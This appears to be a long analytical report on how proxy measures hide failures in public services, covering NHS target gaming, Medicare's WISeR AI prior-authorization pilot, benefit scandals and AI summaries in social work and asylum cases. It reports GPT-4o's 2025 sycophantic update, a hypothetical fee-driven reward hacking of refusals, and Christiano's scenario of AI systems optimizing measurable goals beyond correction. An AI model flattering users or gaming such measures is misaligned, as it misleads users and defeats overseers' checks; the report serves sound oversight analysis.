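But inspectors and auditors also found many ways in which staff had met targets without achieving their purpose. In a third of ambulance services, staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds. In 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time.

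One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Judged only by its waiting times, the hospital would have appeared to be doing well. This closely fits the multitask model, with first appointments as the measured task and follow-ups as the neglected one.

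According to Bevan and Hood, when an organisation is reported to have met its targets, there are four possibilities: all its work may be good, it may have neglected whatever nobody measured, it may have met the targets in a way that defeats their purpose, or it may have altered the data. To tell these apart, the government needed to check the data regularly, since much of it came from the organisations being rated, but it had no systematic programme for doing so. Evidence of gaming mostly emerged by chance or through separate inquiries, so Bevan and Hood could not estimate how much of the reported improvement was genuine. In the studies they reviewed, the share of organisations that had gamed a target ranged from 7 to 33 per cent.

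People did all of this, and many of them must have known what they were doing. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the US and Australia in which staff gave inspectors a useful tip-off on nearly every visit. If an AI system takes over the work, fewer employees may be able to notice a problem and mention it.

### Health costs in place of health needs

A measure can also hide bad results when nobody is gaming it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The programmes were meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Cost was an attractive proxy for those needs. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias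 Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that it summarised them efficiently and was available in many data sets without any cleaning.

Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The software therefore gave them lower scores than their health justified. Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. If the software had treated equally sick patients equally, the share of Black patients among those getting extra help would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

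A buyer who compared the predicted costs with the actual bills could have concluded that the software worked well. The researchers found the problem because they could link the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and other evidence of how sick the patients were. Most outside researchers do not have this kind of access to a commercial system.

This predictive software did what its designers had built it to do, so it is a case of a bad target, not misalignment. Misalignment could escape notice in the same way. If an insurer tracks only what it spends, an AI system that neglects some patients may look accurate or even seem to save money.

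### An update to ChatGPT that users liked

In the third case, a language model behaved in a way its developer did not intend. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it passed the company's checks.

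OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it required before release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the figures were good.

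The satisfaction data were probably accurate, since people often enjoy being agreed with. The mistake was to treat their approval as evidence that the answers were good for them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI recognised the problem within three days and started to withdraw the update on the fourth. It had advantages that a benefits office would lack. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the flattery was visible in the answers. A claimant who receives one refusal letter has no others to compare it with, and the letter leaves out the evidence that the system ignored.

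### Christiano's argument and its critics

The same thing could happen to a whole society. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will make people much better at getting what they can measure, which might lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". It is already easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Machine learning could widen such gaps because it finds strategies by trial and error, which requires a measurable result.

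Christiano expected people to keep up for a while by improving their measures and restricting obvious abuses. As the systems grew more complex, this work would become too difficult for people to do unaided. They would hand it to other AI systems, which would also learn by pursuing something easy to measure. Eventually, many systems pursuing simple goals would work against any serious attempt to fix the problem.

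*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to Christiano's scenario. First, it argues that people usually notice when a new tool is solving the wrong problem and stop using it there. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, the mathematician George Dantzig used his new optimization method to plan his own diet, and the computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually settled for a common-sense diet. Second, the essay finds no clear sign of the scenario by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already in wide use. Third, it asks why ease of measurement should matter more than other limits of the technology, such as its need for large data sets.

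The diet story is reassuring only where the error is obvious. Dantzig knew at once that he couldn't drink 500 gallons of vinegar, but a wrong refusal letter can look the same as a right one. The complaint about a lack of evidence was fair at the time, and the health-cost software is only partial evidence, because its harm came from an ordinary design choice and researchers eventually found it. Developers can often collect more data, but more data about closed cases would not show which claims should have been approved.

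Carl Shulman raised another objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He doubted that the middle stage, in which AI is fairly well aligned but slowly leads society astray, would last. He thought people would either use such systems to build better ones and undo the damage, or lose almost all control. Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

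This debate is about the fate of civilisation. Even if Shulman is right, a benefits office could still have the smaller problem of wrong decisions going unnoticed. Better AI might help the office correct its mistakes, but only if someone first asked whether its decisions were right and collected the information needed to find out.

### When a proxy measure is good enough

Offices need proxy measures, and many work well. Some track things that matter in themselves. Long waits harm claimants, so a benefits office has good reason to track turnaround time, as long as it does not treat speed as evidence that its decisions are correct. Other proxies come very close to measuring the outcome. A pension office that confirms the right sum reached the right account on the right day has checked nearly everything important.

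Rewarding a measured task is also safer when it takes little effort away from the rest of the job. Employers who cannot separate the tasks can watch the neglected one directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often also inspect quality carefully.

The amount of pressure on a measure matters, as the effort example suggests. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* advises against unlimited optimization of a fixed metric and recommends outside checks before a system moves far into unfamiliar territory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several other works that propose limiting how strongly a system optimizes. For instance, an office might use completion figures to spot a backlog but not let a supplier tune its model to raise them.

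Bevan and Hood suggested making checks less predictable. Public bodies could know the standards but not exactly what inspectors will examine or when, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. Bevan and Hood also wanted independent audits of performance data and more in-person visits. They expected these steps to reduce gaming but not end it.

A proxy that works on average may still fail for some people, as the health software did. The remedy was to check whether patients of different races with the same score were equally sick. A benefits office could similarly check whether short and long files with equally strong evidence are equally likely to be approved, but someone would first have to assess the evidence independently.

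Before relying on a set of figures, a manager could ask which of them would change if, from tomorrow, a tenth of the office's refusals were wrong. Turnaround time, completion and template compliance could all stay the same. Successful appeals might increase, but only after some months and only if enough of the people affected appealed.

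## Medical approvals: what reviewers are paid for and scored on

In January 2026, the US government began a pilot in which private companies use AI to help review requests for treatment under Medicare. The government pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse to approve a treatment, and scores them on accuracy and speed. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to traditional Medicare, the government-run plan that insures about half of the 67 million people on Medicare. The rest have private Medicare Advantage plans, whose insurers already use prior authorization widely.

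The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, has published the payment rules and, because of a lawsuit, released many internal records. Few other AI-assisted decision systems have as much public documentation of what their operators reward.

### Why Medicare wanted more checks

Doctors in traditional Medicare earn a fee for each service, so they have a financial reason to provide more services, including unnecessary ones. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) supports the case for the pilot with an estimate from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The commission estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit. Unneeded care can also be dangerous. CMS cites a study estimating that treatment by providers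 whom the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

Medicare had already tried prior authorization on a small scale. After it began requiring approval for a group of outpatient services that includes eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center think WISeR could save Medicare money too.

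The pilot covers 13 kinds of service that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, according to Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The services include steroid injections into the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

### One request, from the clinic to an appeal

Suppose a man in Ohio has chronic back pain and his doctor recommends a steroid injection. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the clinic can either ask for approval first or give the injection and then bill Medicare. If it doesn't ask first, Medicare holds the payment until the state's WISeR contractor has reviewed the medical records, and the clinic may not be paid.

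This clinic asks for approval before giving the injection. The contractor checks that the patient and the injection fall under the pilot, then compares the patient's records with Medicare's coverage rules, which describe when Medicare pays for a service. CMS tells contractors to use "enhanced technology" together with clinicians, but does not specify what each should do. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

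The contractor can approve the request without a clinician's review, but can refuse it only after a clinician has examined it and confirmed that it does not meet the coverage rules. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, therefore prefers the term "AI-assisted" for the process. The guide sets deadlines for decisions but no minimum time for the clinician's review. A clinician who starts from a drafted refusal may be inclined to agree with it.

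If the contractor refuses a request, it must explain why in detail and suggest suitable alternatives. The clinic can add records and resubmit as often as it likes. When resubmitting, it can also ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition.

Appealing is harder, because nobody can appeal the refusal itself. The clinic would first have to give the injection and bill Medicare, which would automatically deny the claim. The clinic or the patient could then appeal that denial through Medicare's usual process. The clinic would be risking its own money, and many patients could not afford to pay if it charged them.

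So if the man goes without the injection, there is no claim to deny and nothing to appeal. Medicare can learn through an appeal that a refusal was wrong only if the patient got the treatment anyway, which is a strong form of the selective labels problem.

### What a refusal is worth

The companies that normally process Medicare claims also review some of them before payment, and CMS pays them for the cost of those reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.) WISeR contractors earn money only from refusals. For each refusal that qualifies, the fee is:

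regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state, over the previous twelve months, for a visit that included the service. It leaves out the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot began. It removes savings that Medicare would probably have made anyway. The quality multiplier depends on the contractor's score for the quarter. A score of 85 per cent or more earns the full fee, a score from 60 to 84 per cent earns 95 per cent of it, and anything lower earns 90 per cent.

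For example, if the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 10 per cent, a contractor with a good score earns $225 for a refusal, and one with the worst possible score earns $202.50. A contractor that fell from the top band to the bottom could make up the lost income by issuing about 11 per cent more refusals that qualify for payment.

When a clinic bills first and the contractor rejects the claim, CMS uses the amount it would have paid on that claim in place of the benchmark. The rest of the formula stays the same.

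CMS pays the contractor nothing if the contractor approves a resubmission that arrives within 120 days, or if an appeal succeeds. If CMS has already paid when the appeal succeeds, it takes back the fee. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents these rules as safeguards against improper refusals. Contractors also bear the cost of every resubmission, and they receive only one fee for a given patient and service, however many times the clinic resubmits. CMS argues that this gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time.

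That argument works for refusals that clinics contest, but if a clinic gives up, the contractor keeps the fee and has no further costs. If clinics successfully challenge one in five of a contractor's wrong refusals and drop the rest, the contractor in the example above earns an average of $180 for each wrong refusal, before its own costs, and nothing for a correct approval.

If the man in Ohio gives up in March and his clinic tries again in August, the 120-day limit will have passed, so the guide treats the August request as a new one. The contractor can approve it and still keep the fee for refusing the injection in March.

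The "savings" in the formula are also a proxy measure, because the formula counts the cost of a refused treatment as money saved. CMS acknowledges in the guide that nobody knows what Medicare would have paid in an individual case without the pilot. If the man later needs an operation because his pain got worse, Medicare saves less or nothing, but the contractor's fee stays the same.

To spare careful doctors paperwork, CMS plans to let providers become exempt from review, starting in July 2026, if they have submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90 per cent of them approved. This should help many patients, but the contractor decides which requests are approved, and therefore who qualifies, and it earns no fees for refusing requests from exempt providers.

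### What counts as accuracy

The quality score reflects accuracy and timeliness. CMS assesses accuracy by auditing whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules. Contractors supply some of the data for their scores, much as English hospitals reported their own waiting times.

It is reasonable to expect reviewers' decisions to agree with coverage rules. The rules draw on medical evidence, and a contractor that invented stricter ones would be doing its job badly. An auditor who read the whole file could also discover that an AI system had overlooked a specialist's letter, as in the disability example. But the audit would not show whether the patient was better off. If a man needed an injection but his clinic forgot to send a required record, the auditor could correctly mark the refusal as accurate under the rules.

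When CMS invited companies to apply, it promised to monitor accuracy, processing times, providers' experience, and effects on the quality of patients' care. The payment documents list accuracy, timeliness, and unspecified "other metrics", but no specific measure of patients' health. CMS may change the measures that affect pay, and it has commissioned an evaluation of the pilot that could examine patients' health. For now, a contractor could earn its full fee for a refusal without anyone checking what happened to the patient.

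The financial penalty for a low score is small, but CMS can also withhold all payment from a company, order it to correct its work, or remove it from the pilot.

### What the released records show

In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the roughly 1,000 pages that EFF published in September. A further release in October included warning letters that CMS had sent to four of the six contractors between January and March.

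Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes the letters CMS sent. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later, it wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. In Ohio, Innovaccer's online portal was still not working after CMS had extended the deadline by a month, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

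The letter to Virtix, in Washington state, came closest to questioning the decisions themselves. CMS had received several complaints from providers and cited blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following CMS guidance. CMS later ordered Virtix to produce a corrective plan because the company had missed deadlines, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* in Healthcare Uncovered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

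Two of the companies' replies are public. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and wrote that it had dealt with most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others. It described its problems as technical, denied that they had affected clinical review, and said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February.

Most of these failures were easy to see, because a missing letter or a broken portal annoys clinics and shows up in routine reports. CMS noticed New Jersey's backlog within about five weeks of launch. A wrong refusal that arrived on time with a plausible explanation would have been much harder to notice.

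In the other records, one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. The number of refusals doesn't show how many were wrong. Medicare chose these services because it thought doctors overused them, so many patients may not have needed treatment. In the early months, many clinics may also have sent incomplete records and won approval later.

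Innovaccer, by contrast, told CMS about a month before the launch that it had not finished testing its software and would approve every request until it had. Automatic approval protects patients from wrongful refusals but does not stop wasteful treatment. Even so, one Ohio provider reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that a request needs.

Ohio providers also described patients in severe pain who cried while they waited for approval. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. Both accounts come from people burdened by the paperwork. The survey covered only 16 hospitals, but the two accounts are still good evidence that some patients waited much longer than CMS intended.

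Delays can also burden patients whose treatment goes ahead. Tahir describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who for several years had driven two and a half hours each way to get a spinal injection every three months. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval, so he had to come back about a month later for the injection. His clinic then wanted him to make a third visit to fill in a form about how he felt. None of the contractors' published performance measures would count the extra driving.

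GAO's May 2026 decision addressed whether CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching WISeR before the notice took effect. The health department argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO disagreed, partly because a change in who reviews claims, and how, could affect which claims Medicare pays. GAO did not assess whether the companies' refusals were right. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary funding law that has kept WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

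### How little the records reveal about the AI

The published evidence concerns incentives and operations. It does not show that any contractor's AI model was misaligned. An investigator would need the operator's instructions and logs of individual files to establish misalignment, as with the refused disability claim.

EFF asked for any tests that CMS or the contractors had run for accuracy, bias or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). EFF's case page lists contracts, audit rules, status reports and company applications among the records it has received, but no such tests. CMS is still releasing documents, so test records may still appear.

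The payment rules could nevertheless affect how a contractor develops its AI. If a company tuned its system to maximize fees minus costs, the system could learn to refuse requests from clinics that rarely resubmit. Those refusals would be reward hacking if the company wanted accurate decisions and used fees as a convenient measure of them, but if the company wanted the refusals, the problem would be the target it chose. There is no evidence that any WISeR contractor has tuned its system this way.

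According to CMS, patients in private Medicare plans receive 9.2 per cent fewer low-value services than patients in traditional Medicare, and prior authorization is a likely reason. Critics of the plans point to government reports of delayed and refused care. In 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used a program called nH Predict to cut short payment for nursing-home care. UnitedHealth denied that the program decided coverage. The case concerns older predictive software and how the insurer used its forecasts. It, too, does not establish that an AI system pursued something its operator did not intend.

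### Fewer procedures, for unknown reasons

The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with other states over the pilot's first six months. If injections fell in the pilot states but not elsewhere, the pilot was a likely cause.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study which found that the pilot reduced spinal injections by about 15 per cent and other targeted services by about 20 per cent relative to other states. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The table below shows the raw changes in the number of procedures, and its last column is a ratio calculated from those figures.

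| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Pilot states relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% | −19% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% | −7% |

CMS planned to require prior authorization for some other services but never did. These services are a useful comparison because the agency had the same concerns about them. The difference for them was not statistically significant, which supports the view that prior authorization caused most of the fall in use of the services that required it. But the difference was in the same direction, so something else may have contributed a little. The pilot states started with unusually high rates of the targeted procedures, and high rates sometimes fall back towards the average without any intervention.

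The raw figures include patients with other insurance, whom the pilot did not cover. If their care did not change, the fall among patients in traditional Medicare was probably larger than the table shows.

The effect weakened between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned what records the contractors wanted, or been cautious at first and then returned to their usual habits. Delays could also explain part of the change. If contractors took weeks to approve requests made in March, some injections would have moved into the second quarter, even if no patient ultimately went without one. A longer study could distinguish treatments that patients missed from those they received late.

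Refusals may not have caused the whole drop either. If Innovaccer approved every request at first, as it had planned, any early drop in Ohio must have come mainly from something else, such as doctors deciding the paperwork was not worth the trouble.

Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) emphasizes the decline. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* adds that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they did not receive. Neprash and Barnett counted procedures, so a hundred fewer injections would lower their count by the same amount whether or not the injections were useful.

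An earlier Medicare programme shows that researchers can measure health outcomes as well as costs. It required approval for repeated, scheduled ambulance rides, which often take patients with kidney failure to dialysis. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* compared changes in both, and found that the programme reduced ambulance use and the total cost of care. It found no increase in hospitalizations. When CMS made the case for WISeR, it cited a related evaluation as evidence that the ambulance programme had not harmed quality of care or access to it.

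The study did find one warning sign, which was that unscheduled dialysis visits rose by about 19 per cent while scheduled dialysis fell by about 1 per cent. The researchers thought some patients might have had to delay treatment, and recommended finding out why patients had needed emergency dialysis.

It would be harder to do the same for back injections, because a patient who misses one may just be in more pain, which billing records do not measure. Missed dialysis does show up in those records, because the patient soon needs urgent care and the hospital bills Medicare for it.

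## Benefits and casework: how long failures lasted and who found them

A patient who goes without an injection may leave no trace in Medicare's records, but people whom a benefits office wrongly accuses of owing money usually know something is wrong, and many complain. Even so, officials in three well-documented scandals, in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, took about two to five years to stop what they were doing or admit it was wrong.

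None of these scandals involved a language model. Two of the systems applied fixed rules, and the third combined a harsh reading of the law with an older kind of predictive software. All three did roughly what officials had set them up to do. The scandals are therefore evidence about how long failures can last in a benefits office and who finds them, but not about misaligned language models.

### Three systems that wrongly demanded money

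Australia's Robodebt scheme aimed to recover overpayments from welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry. The system spread a person's income for the tax year evenly across fortnightly benefit periods. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the system treated the difference as undeclared income.

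Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped working and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed for. The office would then demand back money she was entitled to. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the inquiry, explains that the method assumed stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

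The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits. For years it read the law so strictly that a small mistake, such as parents failing to pay part of their own contribution, could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which claims staff checked. Amnesty International later criticised the model for treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The model gave staff a score but no reasons, so staff could not tell parents why they were under suspicion.

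Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. When a claim did not match an employer's records, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without employee review, and the penalty could reach four times the disputed amount. The agency later reviewed these findings and concluded in 2017 that the system had been wrong in 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 cases it decided alone. An employee had taken part in another 22,600 cases, and 44 per cent of those findings were also wrong.

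| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | MiDAS, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Averaged yearly income and raised debts from the result | Picked claims for checks; officials then demanded full repayment over small errors | Compared claims with employers' records and made fraud findings |
| What officials counted | Debts raised and budget savings | Money recovered from suspected fraud | Fraud findings and penalties collected |
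| People harmed | About 433,000 | 26,000 parents by an early estimate, and more by later ones | About 40,000 |
| Detection delay | About four years (2015 to November 2019) | About five years (2014 to 2019) for the best-documented group of parents | Nearly two years (October 2013 to August 2015) |
| Who exposed it | Recipients, community lawyers and journalists, then a court case | A parents' lawyer, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and journalists | Claimants and their lawyers, then state auditors |

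The Australian figure comes from *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry. It estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts and that the government pursued about 381,000 people for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

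The delays in the table end when officials stopped the practice or publicly accepted that it was wrong, but warnings had reached them much earlier. APRA notes that Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped relying on averaged income alone. In the Netherlands, a lawyer inside the benefits department wrote in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act, and the public learned of her memo only in 2020. If detection means that somebody with the power to act had the facts, detection took less time than the table shows, and officials spent the rest of the delay ignoring or disputing what people already knew.

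### Why the figures looked good

A wrongful debt adds as much to the total recovered as a correct one. Suppose an office sends out 1,000 demands for $2,000 each, and half are wrong. If one in ten of the people wrongly accused gets the demand cancelled, the office can report a reversal rate of 5 per cent and savings of $1.9 million, although it was entitled to only $1 million.

Michigan's penalties went into a fund that grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Dutch managers expected recovered money to cover the cost of looking for fraud. None of the three offices kept a comparable running count of the people it had wrongly accused.

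The people affected often could not see or contest the reason for a decision. To disprove a Robodebt demand, a recipient might need payslips from several years earlier. Some recipients could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Appeals sometimes succeeded, and a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency find the tribunal rulings that raised important legal questions and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended publishing such rulings and giving frontline staff better ways to report problems.

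A language model's failures may be harder to find than the ones in these histories. Robodebt made the same mistake in every averaged case. Once lawyers had shown in court that averaging could not prove one woman's debt, the government could hardly defend the others. A language model might misread one file, skip half of another and handle a third perfectly, so proof that one refusal was wrong would be weak evidence about the next.

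The victims also had a letter demanding money they were sure they did not owe, but someone whose caseworker relied on a poor summary may not know the summary exists. The table can include only failures that somebody eventually found, so it can't give an upper limit on how long a failure can last.

### AI notes in social work

Social workers in many UK councils now use AI tools to transcribe conversations with clients and draft case notes. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, published a study of these tools based on interviews with 39 social workers in 17 councils. Many of the interviewees were enthusiastic and had saved time, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. But councils' own evaluations focused on efficiency, and the Institute called their approach to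 evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch".

In *Scribe and prejudice*, written for the Institute, Parker (2026) says the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people in their care. She also notes that no independent comparison of the tools' accuracy exists. A council choosing between two products can therefore compare their prices and the hours they save, but has little evidence about which makes fewer mistakes.

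The study did find serious errors, including an AI summary that said a person had expressed suicidal thoughts when they had not. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE that a family court might treat such a summary as evidence that a child was at risk. The parent could deny having said it, but some tools delete the original audio within 30 days by default, so nobody could check. JUSTICE adds that the missing recording would also help a parent who falsely denied something they had said.

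The JUSTICE lawyer attributes part of the problem to how the tools are designed. When the audio is poor or contains a long silence, some tools use a language model to fill the gap with plausible text, which makes the transcript easier to read but false statements harder to spot. The published accounts do not establish whether such statements result from ordinary errors or apparent-success-seeking.

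Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often. The study also did not follow clients to find out whether a faulty note had changed their care. According to an extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the interviewees accepted full responsibility for the notes but differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what human oversight involved.

AI notes can also correct human omissions. Joung, Nam and colleagues, in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, gave an AI note-taker to four South Korean social workers who visited older people at home. Over two weeks, the social workers reported that it picked up information they had missed during interviews. Such notes help determine who is eligible for support. But the trial had only four participants and no independent record of the visits, so it could not show whether AI notes had fewer important omissions overall.

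### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office has published a more formal evaluation. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense an asylum interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. A civil servant then decides the claim. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot that compared decision-makers who had the summaries with others who did not. The two groups logged 334 and 95 cases.

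Decision-makers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32 per cent) less on the transcripts. Before anyone used the summaries, specialists had read all of them and removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or missing information. Reviewers later checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share in both groups. None of the problems they recorded were related to the tool, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions.

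That conclusion covers only summaries that specialists had already checked. The pilot could not measure what happens when a decision-maker receives one of the faulty 9 per cent, which is the main risk in ordinary use. The pilot was also small. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions that reviewers checked. If they checked every logged case and about half met the standard, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups in either direction, so a tool that spoiled one decision in twenty could easily have gone unnoticed.

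The evaluation did not follow any claim through to an appeal or track what happened to the person. Doing so at scale would have been hard. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, found that since changing computer systems, the Home Office had been unable to send appeal results back to the units that made the decisions. The Home Office expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

The inspection also found that the department met its goal of cutting undecided claims below 50,000 in November 2025. But it had missed its target for 75 per cent of decisions to be of satisfactory quality for more than two years. Inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of decisions were satisfactory in the latest twelve months. The Home Office's figure for the same period was 62 per cent, and nobody could reconcile the two. In the inspectors' survey, 84 per cent of decision-makers thought senior managers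 put quantity before quality.

AI did not cause most of this, because it happened before the summaries came into general use. Not all the errors hurt claimants. In one internal check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, 37 rested on too little evidence and were probably wrong.

All asylum caseworkers have had the summaries since April 2026. Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 of them and failed 22 per cent, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They sent 56 summaries, including the failures, to a second review, where 30 failed, or about 15 per cent of the original sample. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, but the specialists may have marked more strictly, so the tool did not necessarily get worse.

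Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaigning investigation that drew on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests, estimates that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of summaries. The estimate assumes about 70,000 cases in four months, which seems too many for newly summarised interviews, given that fewer than 50,000 people were waiting for a first decision in late 2025. The true share is probably higher, but even if the tool had produced only 20,000 summaries, it would be about 1 per cent. The investigation also found that the Home Office does not tell claimants when AI has summarised their case and has no plans for an independent audit.

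Ministers rely on the decision-maker as the safeguard. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, states that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reading transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead of the transcript. This is a little too strong, because a good summary can help someone read the full text faster, and users in the pilot said it refreshed their memory of a case. But the Home Office timed the reading without testing how much of each transcript people took in.

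A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in claimants' home countries. In its pilot it saved 37 minutes per case, and users found the answer and its references sufficient for 82 per cent of queries. However, a user who does not know about an important change in a country's policy may be satisfied with an answer that omits it. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of the tool had stopped.

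Some staff have also used chatbots that the Home Office does not allow for this work. Tuckett found evidence that they had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers told inspectors they had dealt with these instances. Tuckett does not say how many letters were involved, or whether any decisions changed. In the survey, 15 per cent of decision-makers had used AI tools other than the two approved ones.

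### A summary with nothing false in it

Suppose a man claims asylum because police in his country have arrested him twice. Early in the interview he gives two different dates for the second arrest. Forty pages later, he explains that one date came from his country's traditional calendar, and that a cousin has since seen a warrant for him. The AI summary reads:

*The claimant reports two arrests and release without charge on both occasions. He gave inconsistent dates for the second arrest. He fears further arrest if he returns.*

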